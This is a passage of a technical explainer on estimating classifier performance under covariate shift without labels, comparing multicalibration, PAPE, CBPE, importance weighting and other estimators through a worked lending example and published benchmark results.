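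The lender's model fails this test. At a score of 0.8, the reference average of w × (Y − 0.8) is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.8 × (−0.1) = −0.08. At a score of 0.2, the average is 0.08. The weighted sum of their absolute values is 0.08, which equals the production ECE. With h = 1, the signed averages cancel and the weighted sum is zero.

The separate scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3 would pass, and would still pass for any other mix of salaried and self-employed applicants, so the lender wouldn't need to know in advance which group would grow. Multicalibration is still a weaker requirement than scoring everyone with their true probability. The self-employed might include plumbers and shopkeepers with different default rates, but this wouldn't bias the estimate unless the proportion of plumbers among them changed.

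### From fairness to unknown populations

Multicalibration comes from research on fairness. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) addresses algorithms that neglect part of a disadvantaged group. For example, if members of a community repay loans less often than average, a lender could give all of them the community's average repayment probability. These scores would be perfectly calibrated for the community but would harm its creditworthy members. Multicalibration therefore requires calibration for every sufficiently large subgroup that a given class of simple rules can pick out, such as combinations of four attributes.

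*Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) connected this idea to statistical inference about new populations. A new population is a reweighted version of the old one, so protecting many subgroups from miscalibration also protects estimates for many future populations. *Multi-CATE* (2024) describes universal adaptability as a single prediction function's ability to estimate an average outcome with little bias under any shift in a broad class, even when the shift isn't known in advance. The usual alternative is to reweight the original data for each new population. According to *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), recent studies found that multicalibrated predictors did as well as standard reweighting, and often better, both overall and within subgroups.

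For an average outcome, such as the share of applicants who default, the weaker property of multi-accuracy is enough if the family contains the density ratio (*HappyMap*, 2023). Multi-accuracy requires only that the average of h(x) × (Y − score) over all cases be close to zero, so errors at different scores may cancel. The lender's original model satisfies this for h = w because its errors of −0.08 and 0.08 cancel. It therefore predicted the overall default rate correctly after the campaign, even though its accuracy estimate was 8 points off.

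Multi-accuracy would also be enough for performance metrics if the lender applied it separately to flagged and passed applicants, using w on one side of the threshold and zero on the other. The expected numbers of true positives and false negatives would then both be correct. Every metric computed from the confusion matrix depends only on those two numbers and the known numbers of flagged and passed applicants, so the scores would not need to be calibrated at every value.

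### What multicalibration costs

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues achieve multicalibration by repeated correction. Their algorithm searches for a subgroup and a score at which the predictions are too high or too low on average, adjusts those predictions, and searches again until it finds no violation. The number of labelled cases that they prove sufficient grows as

log(number of subgroups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

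where γ is the share of the population in the smallest subgroup. Adding subgroups costs little data because of the logarithm. Halving the permitted error α, however, raises the figure about 45-fold, and protecting subgroups of 1% instead of 10% raises it about 32-fold. These are worst-case guarantees, and real data may need far fewer cases.

If the algorithm checks subgroups one by one, its computing time grows in proportion to their number. With 30 yes-or-no features, combinations of four attributes define more than 400,000 subgroups. Some families of subgroups have a structure that allows a faster search, but the paper proves that the task is in general as hard as weak agnostic learning, which researchers believe has no efficient solution for many families.

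Multicalibration does little harm to predictive accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, for any chosen set of predictors, some multicalibrated predictor has an average squared distance from the true probabilities at most 6α above that of the best predictor in the set. With α = 0.01, though, that limit is 0.06, six times the lender's whole grouping loss. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also show that if multicalibration substantially changes a model's predictions, it makes them more accurate.

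The hardest requirement for the lender is that the family contain the density ratio of a shift that hasn't happened yet. Białek and colleagues show what happens if it doesn't:

production ECE ≤ α + smallest reference average of |h(x) − w(x)| over the functions in H

If the lender had checked only ordinary calibration, H would contain just h(x) = 1. Its average distance from w would be 0.8, so the theorem would limit the calibration error only to 80 points, ten times the actual error. This limit is loose because it allows the label to be as far from the score as possible wherever the weights are wrong. The covariance bound gives 8 points for the same shift, but only because it uses the grouping loss, which the lender wouldn't know.

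Making the family larger reduces the distance to w, but it increases the computation and may be infeasible with many features, as Białek and colleagues point out. They also object that correcting the scores can change the model's decisions. A lender could avoid this by keeping the old decisions and using the corrected scores only for estimation, as long as it checked the corrected scores' calibration separately for flagged and passed applicants. The lender would still be preparing for a family of possible shifts, even though the current applications already contain evidence of the one that occurred.

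## Recalibrating the scores with density ratios

The lender can see from its new applications that nine in ten applicants are now self-employed, but CBPE doesn't use this information. Białek and colleagues propose probabilistic adaptive performance estimation (PAPE), which estimates from the inputs how the mix of applicants has changed and refits the calibration map for the new mix.

### How PAPE works

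PAPE needs labelled reference cases, the inputs of the production cases, and the classifier's scores for both. Białek and colleagues fit it separately to each window, because each window may have a different mix. The steps are:

1. Pool the reference and production inputs, and train a second classifier to tell the two datasets apart. Its output h(x) is the estimated probability that a case with inputs x comes from production.
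2. Give each reference case the weight w = (n_ref / n_prod) × h / (1 − h), where n_ref and n_prod are the numbers of reference and production cases.
3. Fit a calibration map to the reference scores and labels, counting each case in proportion to its weight.
4. Apply the map to the production scores.
5. Compute the metrics from the calibrated scores, as in CBPE.

The formula in the second step comes from Bayes' rule. Among pooled cases with inputs x, the odds of coming from production are

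h / (1 − h) = (n_prod × p_production(x)) / (n_ref × p_reference(x))

Multiplying by n_ref / n_prod leaves the density ratio. Suppose the lender has 10,000 reference applicants and 2,000 new ones:

| Group | Reference cases | Production cases | h | h / (1 − h) | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 5,000 | 200 | 0.038 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Self-employed | 5,000 | 1,800 | 0.265 | 0.36 | 1.8 |

The two groups are equally common at each score in the reference data, so the weighted default rates are

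- at a score of 0.8: (0.2 × 90% + 1.8 × 70%) / (0.2 + 1.8) = 72%
- at a score of 0.2: (0.2 × 10% + 1.8 × 30%) / (0.2 + 1.8) = 28%

The new map therefore turns 0.8 into 0.72 and 0.2 into 0.28. Of the 2,000 new applicants, the lender flags 1,000 and passes 1,000. The expected counts are 720 true positives, 280 false positives, 280 false negatives and 720 true negatives. Estimated accuracy, precision, recall and F1 are all 72%, which match the true values.

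Recalibrating with exact weights works for any covariate shift within the range of the reference data, because the weighted share of positives at each score then equals the share in production.

The recalibrated scores are right only for this mix of applicants. A salaried applicant scored 0.8 still has a 90% chance of defaulting, but the map gives 72%. If the next window had equal numbers of both groups, the same map would estimate accuracy at 72%, while the true accuracy would be 80%.

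### Why the map can reorder the scores

Standard calibration maps never reverse the order of two scores, because users usually want the calibrated scores to rank cases as the classifier did. PAPE doesn't need this restriction, because the lender still flags applicants by their raw scores and uses the calibrated scores only to estimate performance. PAPE doesn't change the classifier, which doesn't have to be calibrated beforehand.

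A covariate shift can reverse the order of the true default rates, so that a higher score goes with a lower rate. Suppose the lender's model also gave a score of 0.75 to pensioners, 75% of whom default. After the campaign, applicants scored 0.8 default 72% of the time, less often than pensioners. Isotonic regression can't represent a reversal and would merge the two scores. This would do no harm here because the lender flags both groups.

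Białek and colleagues therefore allow any regression model as the map. In their experiments they used LightGBM both for the map and for the classifier that separates the datasets. However, a flexible map needs more labelled cases.

### Earlier work on weighted calibration

Three papers from 2020 had already proposed weighted calibration, though not for estimating performance.

In *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, Pampari and Ermon prove that the average calibration loss on production data equals the average of w × loss on reference data. Any method that fits a map by minimising an average loss can therefore minimise the production loss by weighting each reference loss by w. The fitted map may still be miscalibrated, even with exact weights. For example, if the true default rates after a shift were 72% at a score of 0.8 and 12% at a score of 0.2, no single temperature could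 fit both.

Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, allow for error in the weights. They bound the average squared calibration error in production by a weighted classification error plus a term for the error of the classifier that separates the datasets. They multiply the second term by (1 + U)⁴, where U is the largest possible weight, which is a factor of about 61 for the lender and about 194,000 if U is 20. The first term is a kind of Brier score, which stays above zero whenever labels are uncertain, so the bound for the lender's repaired scores is at least 0.2 even though their calibration error is zero. The bound is more useful as a training objective than as a limit on the error.

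The most direct guarantee is by Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, who divide the scores into B bins and take the weighted share of positives in each. If the weights are known exactly and lie between L and U, then with probability at least 1 − α the error in every bin is at most

c × (U/L)² × √(B × ln(6B/α) / (2n))

for n labelled cases and a constant c, provided n is large enough. The result assumes nothing else about how inputs and labels are distributed. They also prove that one-to-one maps such as Platt scaling can't have a guarantee of this kind even without a shift, which is a reason to use bins. But the price for the shift is steep. The lender's U/L is 9, so the bound is 81 times as large as without a shift, and making up for that would take 81², or 6,561, times as many cases. The actual loss of precision is far smaller, as the effective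 sample size below shows. For estimated weights, Gupta and colleagues prove only that the calibration error vanishes eventually, if the estimates converge to the true weights at every input.

Later work has mostly tried to make the weighting more reliable. Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, choose the temperature that minimises a weighted estimate of ECE. They add a learned parameter to reduce the bias from wrong weights and a correction to reduce the variance.

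Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, also adjust for having labels only for accepted applicants. They divide each labelled case's density ratio by its probability of having been labelled. If a type of applicant had a 25% chance of acceptance, each accepted applicant of that type counts four times. This works only if the recorded inputs include everything relevant to default that affected acceptance.

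### Errors in the weights

Białek and colleagues' bound for multicalibration with imperfect weights can be adapted to PAPE. Let ŵ be the estimated weight and c(v) the calibrated score for raw score v. Then

production ECE ≤ weighted calibration error + reference average of |ŵ(x) − w(x)|

where the weighted calibration error is

Σ P_reference(score = v) × |reference average of ŵ(x) × (Y − c(v)) at score v|

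To prove this, we write the production gap at each score as a reference average of w × (Y − c(v)) and replace w with ŵ + (w − ŵ). The ŵ part gives the first term. The w − ŵ part can't exceed the average of |w − ŵ|, because Y − c(v) lies between −1 and 1. The bound also applies to the accuracy estimate if cases with the same raw score always get the same decision.

The bound is usually loose. Suppose the lender's second classifier underestimates the change and gives weights of 0.4 and 1.6 instead of 0.2 and 1.8. The weights are off by 0.2 on average, so the bound allows an error of 20 points. The map would turn 0.8 into 0.74 and 0.2 into 0.26, and the accuracy estimate would be 74%, only 2 points too high.

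The actual error is smaller because a wrong weight matters only if it changes the mix of true probabilities at a score. If the estimated weights have the right average at each score, and the map fits the weighted data exactly, the production ECE is at most

(root-mean-square error of the weights) × √(grouping loss)

For the lender this is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which is the actual error. Multiplying every weight at a score by the same number leaves the weighted share of positives unchanged, so the factor n_ref / n_prod has no effect on a map made of weighted averages.

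Large weights are the hardest to estimate because they are the most sensitive to errors in h. With equally large datasets, w = h / (1 − h), so raising h from 0.50 to 0.52 raises the weight from 1 to 1.08, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.97 raises the weight from 19 to 32. The second classifier must therefore be well calibrated, which *KMM-CP* (2026) identifies as a weakness of the approach. The paper instead uses kernel mean matching, which works without the second classifier and chooses weights that bring many averages of the reference data close to those of the production data. The lender can check a few such averages for any set of weights. For example, the weighted share of self-employed applicants in the reference data should be 90%.

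A flexible classifier may also overfit by partly memorising which cases came from which dataset, which makes its h too low for the reference cases it trained on. This matters because h is rarely too low by the same proportion everywhere. NannyML's *Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE)* lists steps in which the classifier trains on all the reference cases and then scores the same cases. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) avoids the problem by splitting the data into parts and scoring each part with a classifier trained on the others.

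Errors caused by bad weights can also look like a change in the labels (concept shift). *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which recalibrates language models that grade other models' answers, does not infer concept shift just because one weighting procedure has failed.

### Applicants with no counterpart in the reference data

Suppose 10% of the new applicants are students and the reference data contain none. Students have no density ratio, and reweighting other applicants cannot show how often students default. PAPE still produces an estimate, but the students don't affect the weighted default rates or the map, because only reference cases have weights. A student scored 0.8 therefore gets a calibrated score of 0.72, like any other applicant with that score. If nine-tenths of the other applicants are self-employed, as before, the estimated accuracy is 72%. The true accuracy could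 be anywhere from 64.8%, if the model is wrong about every student, to 74.8%, if it is right about all of them.

If the weights are exact, their average over the reference data equals the share of production cases that have counterparts there, which is 90% in this example. An average well below 1 suggests that part of the production data lies outside the reference data, although errors in the second classifier can lower the average too. The lender can also inspect production cases with h close to 1.

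### When a few cases carry most of the weight

Even when the reference and production data overlap, the overlap can be too thin. Suppose 1,000 reference applicants share a score, and 10 of them are taxi drivers. In production the score is equally common, but 30% of the applicants who get it are taxi drivers. Each taxi driver in the reference data therefore has a weight of 30, and everyone else has a weight of about 0.71.

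If 50% of the taxi drivers and 80% of the others default, the correct calibrated score is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 80% = 71%. The lender has to estimate the taxi drivers' rate from 10 people, so each person's outcome moves the score by 3 points. The calibrated score has a standard error of 4.8 points, compared with 1.4 points for an estimate from 1,000 labelled cases drawn from production.

The usual summary of this loss is the effective sample size:

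effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size comes from the variance of a weighted average. If n independent outcomes each have variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ² × Σw² / (Σw)², the same as an unweighted average of (Σw)² / Σw² outcomes. The 1,000 applicants have an effective sample size of 105. For the lender's original 10,000 reference cases, with weights of 0.2 and 1.8, it is about 6,100.

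A large effective sample size does not prove that the weights are adequate. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) objects that the formula ignores the quantity the user wants to average. The effective sample size also never falls below 1, even when the true variance is infinite. The formula uses only the weights of the cases in the sample, which can hide the problem completely. With 100 reference applicants at that score instead of 1,000, there is a 37% chance that none is a taxi driver. If none is, all the weights will be equal, the effective sample size will be 100, and the calibrated score will come out near 80% instead of 71%. Only the average weight, about 0.7, would indicate a problem.

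Capping the weights reduces the variance but introduces bias. For the 1,000 applicants:

| Largest weight allowed | Average calibrated score | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (no cap) | 71.0% | 4.8 points | 4.8 points |
| 20 | 73.3% | 3.7 points | 4.3 points |
| 10 | 76.3% | 2.3 points | 5.7 points |

The best cap depends on how different the taxi drivers' default rate is, which is what the lender is trying to find out.

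### Why many features make it harder

Small shifts in many features combine into extreme weights. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed, and the mean of each one moves by half a standard deviation. The average of w² is then e^(0.25d) for d features, so 10,000 reference cases shrink rapidly:

| Features that shift | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 7,800 |
| 10 | about 820 |
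| 20 | about 67 |
| 30 | about 6 |

These figures are for a lender that knows the density ratio exactly. Estimating the ratio adds further error, and Białek and colleagues expect PAPE to do best on data with few features. Theory is of limited help because density ratios between normal distributions like these are unbounded, and much of the existing work assumes that the ratio is either bounded or known, according to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026).

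One response is to estimate the ratio from fewer variables. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), which studies prediction sets for tasks such as image recognition, found that estimating ratios from the model's vector of scores worked better than using the raw inputs. This doesn't help PAPE with a binary classifier, because a ratio that depends only on the score is the same for every case with that score. The weighted map then equals the unweighted one, and PAPE becomes CBPE.

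Pampari and Ermon, as well as Park and colleagues, instead keep the weights small by using learned features on which the two datasets look alike. This is risky for monitoring, because features that left out employment status would make the lender's two datasets look identical. All the weights would then be 1, and the accuracy estimate would return to 80%. Leaving out features is safe only if they don't help to predict default among applicants with the same score and the same values of the remaining features.

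### PAPE and importance weighting

The density ratios can also give an accuracy estimate without any calibration. Importance weighting takes the labelled reference cases and computes the weighted share of decisions that were right:

Σ(w × correct) / Σw

where *correct* is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. The lender's model is right about 90% of salaried and 70% of self-employed applicants, so the estimate is (0.2 × 90% + 1.8 × 70%) / 2 = 72%, the same as PAPE's.

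The two methods are closer than they look. Consider the crudest version of PAPE, in which the map has one bin for flagged cases and one for passed cases. Let a be the weighted share of positives among flagged reference cases, and b the same share among passed ones. Every flagged production case then gets a calibrated score of a, and every passed one gets b. If Q is the share of production cases that the classifier flags, PAPE's accuracy estimate is

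Q × a + (1 − Q) × (1 − b)

Importance weighting gives the same expression, but with Q replaced by the weighted share of reference cases that the classifier flagged. With two bins, PAPE is therefore importance weighting stratified by prediction. It takes the share of each prediction from the production data and uses the weights only within each group. Both methods estimate precision as a.

Using the true Q protects PAPE from some errors in the weights. Suppose a classifier is right about 70% of flagged cases and 95% of passed ones, and it flags 20% of production cases, so its accuracy is 90%. If the weights wrongly imply that it flags 30%, importance weighting gives 87.5%, while PAPE still gives 90% as long as a and b are right.

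With more bins, PAPE is importance weighting stratified by score, provided no bin contains both flagged and passed cases. Given exact weights and enough data, any number of bins gives the correct accuracy, because the weights remove the bias and finer bins affect only the variance. If the weights are wrong, finer bins can also reduce the bias. In the extreme case where all applicants with the same score have the same true probability, the weighted share of positives at that score is right whatever the weights are. PAPE with a separate bin for each score is therefore correct if either the weights are right or the score captures everything relevant in the inputs, whereas importance weighting depends on the weights being right.

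Statisticians call an estimator with two such chances doubly robust. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022) constructs a general version. The method is to model the expected loss from all the inputs, average it over the production cases, and correct that average with the model's weighted errors on the reference cases. In binned PAPE, the loss model uses only the score, and the correction is zero because the weighted errors in each bin cancel.

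Morrison and colleagues applied their methods to a lung cancer model, using 25,825 trial participants with known outcomes and a national survey sample of 189 people whose outcomes were unknown. For the Brier score, the weighting estimate's standard error was 12% larger than the doubly robust estimate's and 53% larger than that of the loss model alone. The loss model's estimate is correct only if the model fits well, so its small standard error is not a reason to prefer it.

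### Which method varies less

Białek and colleagues argue in an appendix that PAPE is likely to vary less than importance weighting, at least for small shifts. For the case of no shift, they derive a variance for PAPE that is never larger than importance weighting's, but the derivation has two faults.

First, it draws the importance-weighted cases from the production data. Importance weighting needs labels, which are in the reference data, and its weights are correct only for reference cases. If the lender applied the formula to production cases, it would get an accuracy of 0.1 × 0.2 × 90% + 0.9 × 1.8 × 70%, or 115%.

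Second, the derivation treats PAPE's calibration map as fixed. After the shift, every decision by the lender's model has an estimated 72% chance of being right, so the formula gives PAPE a variance of zero. But that estimate comes from a limited number of reference labels, the same ones that importance weighting uses.

A correct comparison includes both datasets. Let A be the long-run accuracy in production and z the calibrated probability that a decision is right. For known weights, a binned map and large samples, the variances around A are:

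- PAPE: (production variance of z) / n_prod + (reference average of w² × (correct − z)²) / n_ref
- Importance weighting: (reference average of w² × (correct − A)²) / n_ref

PAPE's variance has the same two parts as the one Morrison and colleagues derive for their estimator, one from the production inputs and one from the reference labels. Take the earlier classifier whose decisions are right with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 equally often. With 10,000 reference cases, a window of 2,000 and no shift, the standard deviations in percentage points are:

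| Calculation | PAPE | Importance weighting |
|---|---|---|
| The appendix's formulas | 0.26 | 0.93 |
| Corrected, error in long-run accuracy | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Corrected, error in the window's realised accuracy | 0.97 | 1.01 |

Importance weighting estimates long-run accuracy better than PAPE, because it averages over 10,000 cases while PAPE depends on the mix of scores in one window of 2,000. PAPE is slightly better at estimating realised accuracy, because an unusually easy or hard window moves its estimate in the right direction. When there is no shift, PAPE has this advantage for any sample sizes.

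A shift can change which method varies less when estimating long-run accuracy, because large weights make the reference data less informative. As a rough guide, if the weights are unrelated to the scores and to whether decisions are right, PAPE varies less when the window has more cases than the effective sample size of the reference data. For the lender after the campaign, both methods have a standard deviation of 0.59 points. Every decision has the same z, so knowing the mix of scores gives PAPE no advantage.

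Białek and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing between the methods on a given sample. It has the same two faults and compares sums where the derivation requires averages, so it isn't a sound basis for the choice.

The corrected formulas leave out the error from estimating the weights, which affects both methods. They also understate how well importance weighting can follow a single window, because weights estimated from that window already reflect some of its mix. Experiments are therefore needed to determine which method gives better estimates on real data.

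## How the estimates compare with true performance in tests

Białek and colleagues compared PAPE with CBPE, importance weighting and five other estimators on US census data with known labels. Two of those five are central to a dispute over whether calibration helps at all.

### The rival estimators

The simplest baseline is to assume that nothing has changed and use the performance measured on the reference data as the estimate for every window. A method is worth running only if its estimates are more accurate than this baseline.

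*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC), the cut-off method in the seven-classifier simulation. ATC sets a confidence cut-off so that the share of reference cases above it equals the classifier's accuracy on the reference data. The share of production cases above the same cut-off is then the accuracy estimate. This estimate can be wrong even when the scores are perfectly calibrated, because ATC treats every case above the cut-off as right and every case below it as wrong. Suppose confidence is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, which gives an accuracy of 75% and a cut-off of 0.625. If production cases then all have confidence between 0.5 and 0.75, accuracy falls to 62.5%, but ATC estimates 50%. Kivimäki and colleagues saw the same bias in a simulation with calibrated scores, where ATC increasingly underestimated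 accuracy as the shift grew, while average confidence stayed accurate.

Guillory and colleagues proposed difference of confidences (DoC) in 2021. It fits a regression on artificially shifted copies of the labelled data to predict the change in accuracy from the change in average confidence. Białek and colleagues made these copies by random resampling, so their regression captures how correctness varies with confidence among individual cases. In that case, DoC amounts to average confidence with a linear calibration map.

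A simpler version of DoC subtracts the fall in average confidence from the reference accuracy. It can beat average confidence even when a model's calibration improves. For example, if a model's overconfidence shrinks from 5 points to 4, average confidence overestimates accuracy by 4 points, while the simpler DoC underestimates it by only 1. Kivimäki and colleagues are therefore too strict when they say that the simpler DoC can do better only if a model starts out over- or underconfident and its calibration then worsens.

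Confidence optimal transport (COT) pairs each production score with a label, using positives and negatives in the same proportions as in the reference data. It chooses the pairs that minimize the total distance between scores and labels, and the average distance is the estimated error rate. COT would pair the lender's scores of 0.8 with positives and those of 0.2 with negatives, so it would estimate an error of 20% both before and after the advertising campaign.

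Reverse testing trains a second model on the production inputs to copy the classifier's decisions, then measures the second model's performance on the labelled reference data. Białek and colleagues added a regression that converts changes in the second model's performance into changes in the classifier's.

### The dispute over calibration

Guillory and colleagues found that average confidence worked better with a neural network's raw scores than after temperature scaling, which suggests that calibration can make estimates worse. Garg and colleagues, who proposed ATC, found that calibration improved almost every estimate they tested, including average confidence and DoC. Kivimäki and colleagues describe this disagreement and point out that neither paper reports how large the calibration errors were before or after scaling. They suggest that this omission might explain the conflict.

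The suggestion is plausible because a temperature fitted on reference data can either raise or lower production scores. Suppose a network has an accuracy of 90% on the reference data but an average confidence of 85%, and temperature scaling raises that average to 90%. After a shift, accuracy drops to 75%, while the raw confidence averages 78% and the scaled confidence averages 84%. The raw scores then give the better estimate by luck. For an overconfident network, scaling would lower the scores and probably help.

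In Guillory and colleagues' own results, average confidence matched or beat DoC for networks trained with a kind of data augmentation known to improve calibration, which gives some support to Kivimäki and colleagues' explanation. But that explanation remains a hypothesis, because Kivimäki and colleagues did not measure the calibration errors of the original networks.

In their simulation of seven simpler classifiers, calibration mostly improved the estimates. Isotonic regression cut the mean error of average confidence from 2.4 to 1.3 points when the true boundary was a straight line, and from 6.1 to 4.2 points when it was a ring. But it raised the error of ATC on the ring from 8.6 to 12.6 points. The largest of those errors probably arose because isotonic regression often gives many cases the same score, and ATC's cut-off can't separate tied cases.

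### The census study

Białek and colleagues used five prediction tasks built from US census surveys, on income, public health coverage, moving house, employment and travel time to work. They made a separate dataset for each task in each of the 50 states, 250 in total. They trained five types of model on the 2015 data in each dataset: logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM. They used the 2016 data as reference data and the 2017 and 2018 data as production data. After they dropped combinations of dataset and model with too little reference data or a model worse than chance, 959 combinations remained, with 36,557 windows of 2,000 people each.

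An error of one percentage point matters more when accuracy is stable from window to window than when it fluctuates a lot. Each error was therefore divided by the metric's standard error, which was measured for every case by drawing 500 random samples of 2,000 observations from the reference data. For a classifier with 80% accuracy, one standard error is about 0.9 percentage points.

If the metric varied only by chance, the no-change estimate would have an average error of about 0.8 units. This is √(2/π), the average distance in standard deviations between a normally distributed value and its mean. An estimator that uses the scores can have a slightly lower error, because it can detect when a window happens to contain easy cases.

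| Estimator | Accuracy, average error | AUROC, average error | F1, average error | Accuracy, root-mean-square error | F1, root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 | 2.88 | 8.23 |
| Reverse testing | 2.31 | 1.85 | 2.06 | 5.41 | 4.74 |
| COT | 2.10 | – | – | 4.31 | – |
| ATC | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 | 2.79 | 9.06 |
| DoC | 1.13 | 1.37 | 2.56 | 1.80 | 8.52 |
| CBPE | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1.75 | 2.12 |
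| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.40 | 1.74 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.34 |

The errors from assuming no change are well above 0.8, so performance did change, and F1 changed most. PAPE has the lowest error in every column. For accuracy, COT and reverse testing have larger errors than assuming no change.

The F1 and AUROC columns are a poor test of ATC and DoC, which were designed to estimate accuracy. Białek and colleagues had to improvise versions for the other two metrics. For example, they set ATC's cut-off for F1 so that the share of cases above it equalled the reference F1, although F1 isn't a share of cases. On accuracy, DoC comes close to CBPE, as one would expect, because DoC applies a linear function to average confidence.

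The average errors make the estimators look more alike than they are, because every figure includes the same chance variation in the labels. The root-mean-square errors allow a rough correction, since the variances of independent errors add up. Chance contributes about 1 to each squared error. Subtracting it leaves these errors in estimated accuracy, with the last column for a classifier that is right 80% of the time:

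| Estimator | Error without chance, in standard errors | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.70 | 2.4 |
| CBPE | 1.44 | 1.3 |
| Importance weighting | 0.98 | 0.9 |
| PAPE | 0.80 | 0.7 |

Most of PAPE's improvement over CBPE comes from using density ratios, which importance weighting also does. PAPE improves on importance weighting by a further 18% in relative terms, or about 0.2 percentage points.

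For F1, CBPE has a slightly lower average error than importance weighting but a clearly higher root-mean-square error. Its estimates were usually a little closer but sometimes far off, and a monitoring team would care most about those large errors.

### Large changes and small windows

Białek and colleagues also grouped the windows by how far realised performance differed from its reference level. PAPE gave the most accurate estimates over nearly the whole range, and its advantage was largest where performance had changed most. Importance weighting was more accurate than CBPE in most groups. ATC and DoC were competitive only when estimating accuracy, and only when the change was small.

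Sorting the windows by how much performance actually changed distorts this comparison at both ends. The no-change estimate's error equals the change, so it must look good in the first groups and bad in the last ones. The last groups also include windows where measured performance changed a lot partly by chance, and no estimator could have predicted that part. The ranking of the estimators within a group is more informative than the rise in their errors from one group to the next.

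A separate test varied the window size from 100 to 5,000 cases, but only for the AUROC of one LightGBM model, which predicted employment in California. Every method did worse in smaller windows, and importance weighting declined the most. Białek and colleagues argue that importance weighting is vulnerable in small samples because it averages labels that are either 0 or 1. But those labels come from the reference data, whose size doesn't depend on the window. Noisy weights are a likelier cause, because the classifier that separates the two datasets has as few as 100 production cases to learn from. PAPE uses the same weights but takes the mix of scores directly from the window.

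### How much the ranking proves

The paper reports that PAPE beat the second-best method on every measure with a p-value of 0.0. The tests used more than 36,000 pairs of errors, enough to make even a trivial difference significant if the pairs were independent. They are not independent, because all the windows from one case share a reference dataset, and the five models for one state and task make predictions about the same people. The number of independent comparisons is closer to the number of states than to the number of windows. The averages also count each window equally, so populous states dominate them.

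The choice of calibration map is a bigger concern. Białek and colleagues write that they tried several maps and chose LightGBM because it performed best overall. If they compared the maps on the windows they used for the final results, PAPE and CBPE had an advantage over importance weighting, which has no map. That advantage could account for part of a margin of 0.07 standard errors.

Three of the four authors work for NannyML, whose library includes both CBPE and PAPE. The paper passed review at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, but none of the tests described here is an independent replication of the census ranking.

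### PAPE on TableShift

In the census data, the shifts are whatever happened between 2016 and 2018. Białek and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight TableShift tasks, where the shifts are larger and need not be covariate shifts. Kivimäki and colleagues go further and say that all the TableShift datasets show concept shift, which density ratios can't correct. These are the average errors, again in standard errors:

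| Estimator | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.11 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| ATC | 1.94 | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| DoC | 1.74 | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| CBPE | 1.79 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Importance weighting | 1.59 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| PAPE | 1.52 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

PAPE again ranks first, but its accuracy error is nearly twice what chance alone would give. Its F1 error is below the 0.8 expected from chance. This can happen because the standard error is calculated from the reference data, and F1 may vary less in the production windows.

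This test was easier than real monitoring. Some of the shifted datasets had fewer than 2,000 cases, too few for a single window, so Białek and colleagues merged the shifted and unshifted data. They merged the labelled data too, so every estimator learned from labelled examples of the shifted population. On the task that predicts students' answers, for instance, these examples included answers from the new schools, where CBPE was off by 31.6 points in the test described earlier. A lender in the same position would already know whether some of its new kind of applicants had repaid. The results therefore show how well the methods follow a changing mix of two known populations, but they are much weaker evidence of how the methods would perform on an entirely new one.

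### Finding quasars behind the Milky Way

CBPE has estimated performance well under at least one large shift without density ratios. Humphrey and colleagues trained three classifiers to identify quasars, the bright centres of distant galaxies, from the colours and brightness of objects in one strip of sky. They then applied the classifiers to the rest of a sample of about 350,000 objects. F1 fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2 in areas crowded with Milky Way stars.

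CBPE's estimates fell with the true F1 and differed from it by 11–12% on average, or about 0.02 when F1 is 0.2. This may be partly because colours separate most stars from most quasars well enough for the scores to remain reliable when stars become more common. Six of the eight authors worked for NannyML, and the test covers only one dataset and one metric.

### Chest X-rays

Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), a group outside the company, report a less favourable result in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*. They used three public collections of chest X-rays and trained one network per collection for each of three conditions: fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung. They tested each of the nine networks on new images from its own collection and on images from the other two.

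They also extended ATC and DoC to the whole confusion matrix. The extended ATC uses one cut-off for flagged images, chosen to reproduce the reference precision, and another for passed images, chosen to reproduce the share of them that really are negative. The extended DoC makes two separate corrections in the same way. Either method can then fill in the confusion matrix from the numbers of flagged and passed images. The table gives the average errors in percentage points, first on the network's own collection and then on the others:

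| Estimator | Accuracy: own, others | Precision: own, others | F1: own, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBPE | 2.4, 6.4 | 47.1, 47.6 | 30.4, 31.4 |
| ATC | 0.3, 6.4 | 0.8, 23.6 | 1.2, 25.4 |
| Extended ATC | 0.4, 2.8 | 0.9, 14.8 | 1.3, 14.0 |
| DoC | 0.3, 6.8 | 0.8, 19.2 | 1.0, 20.1 |
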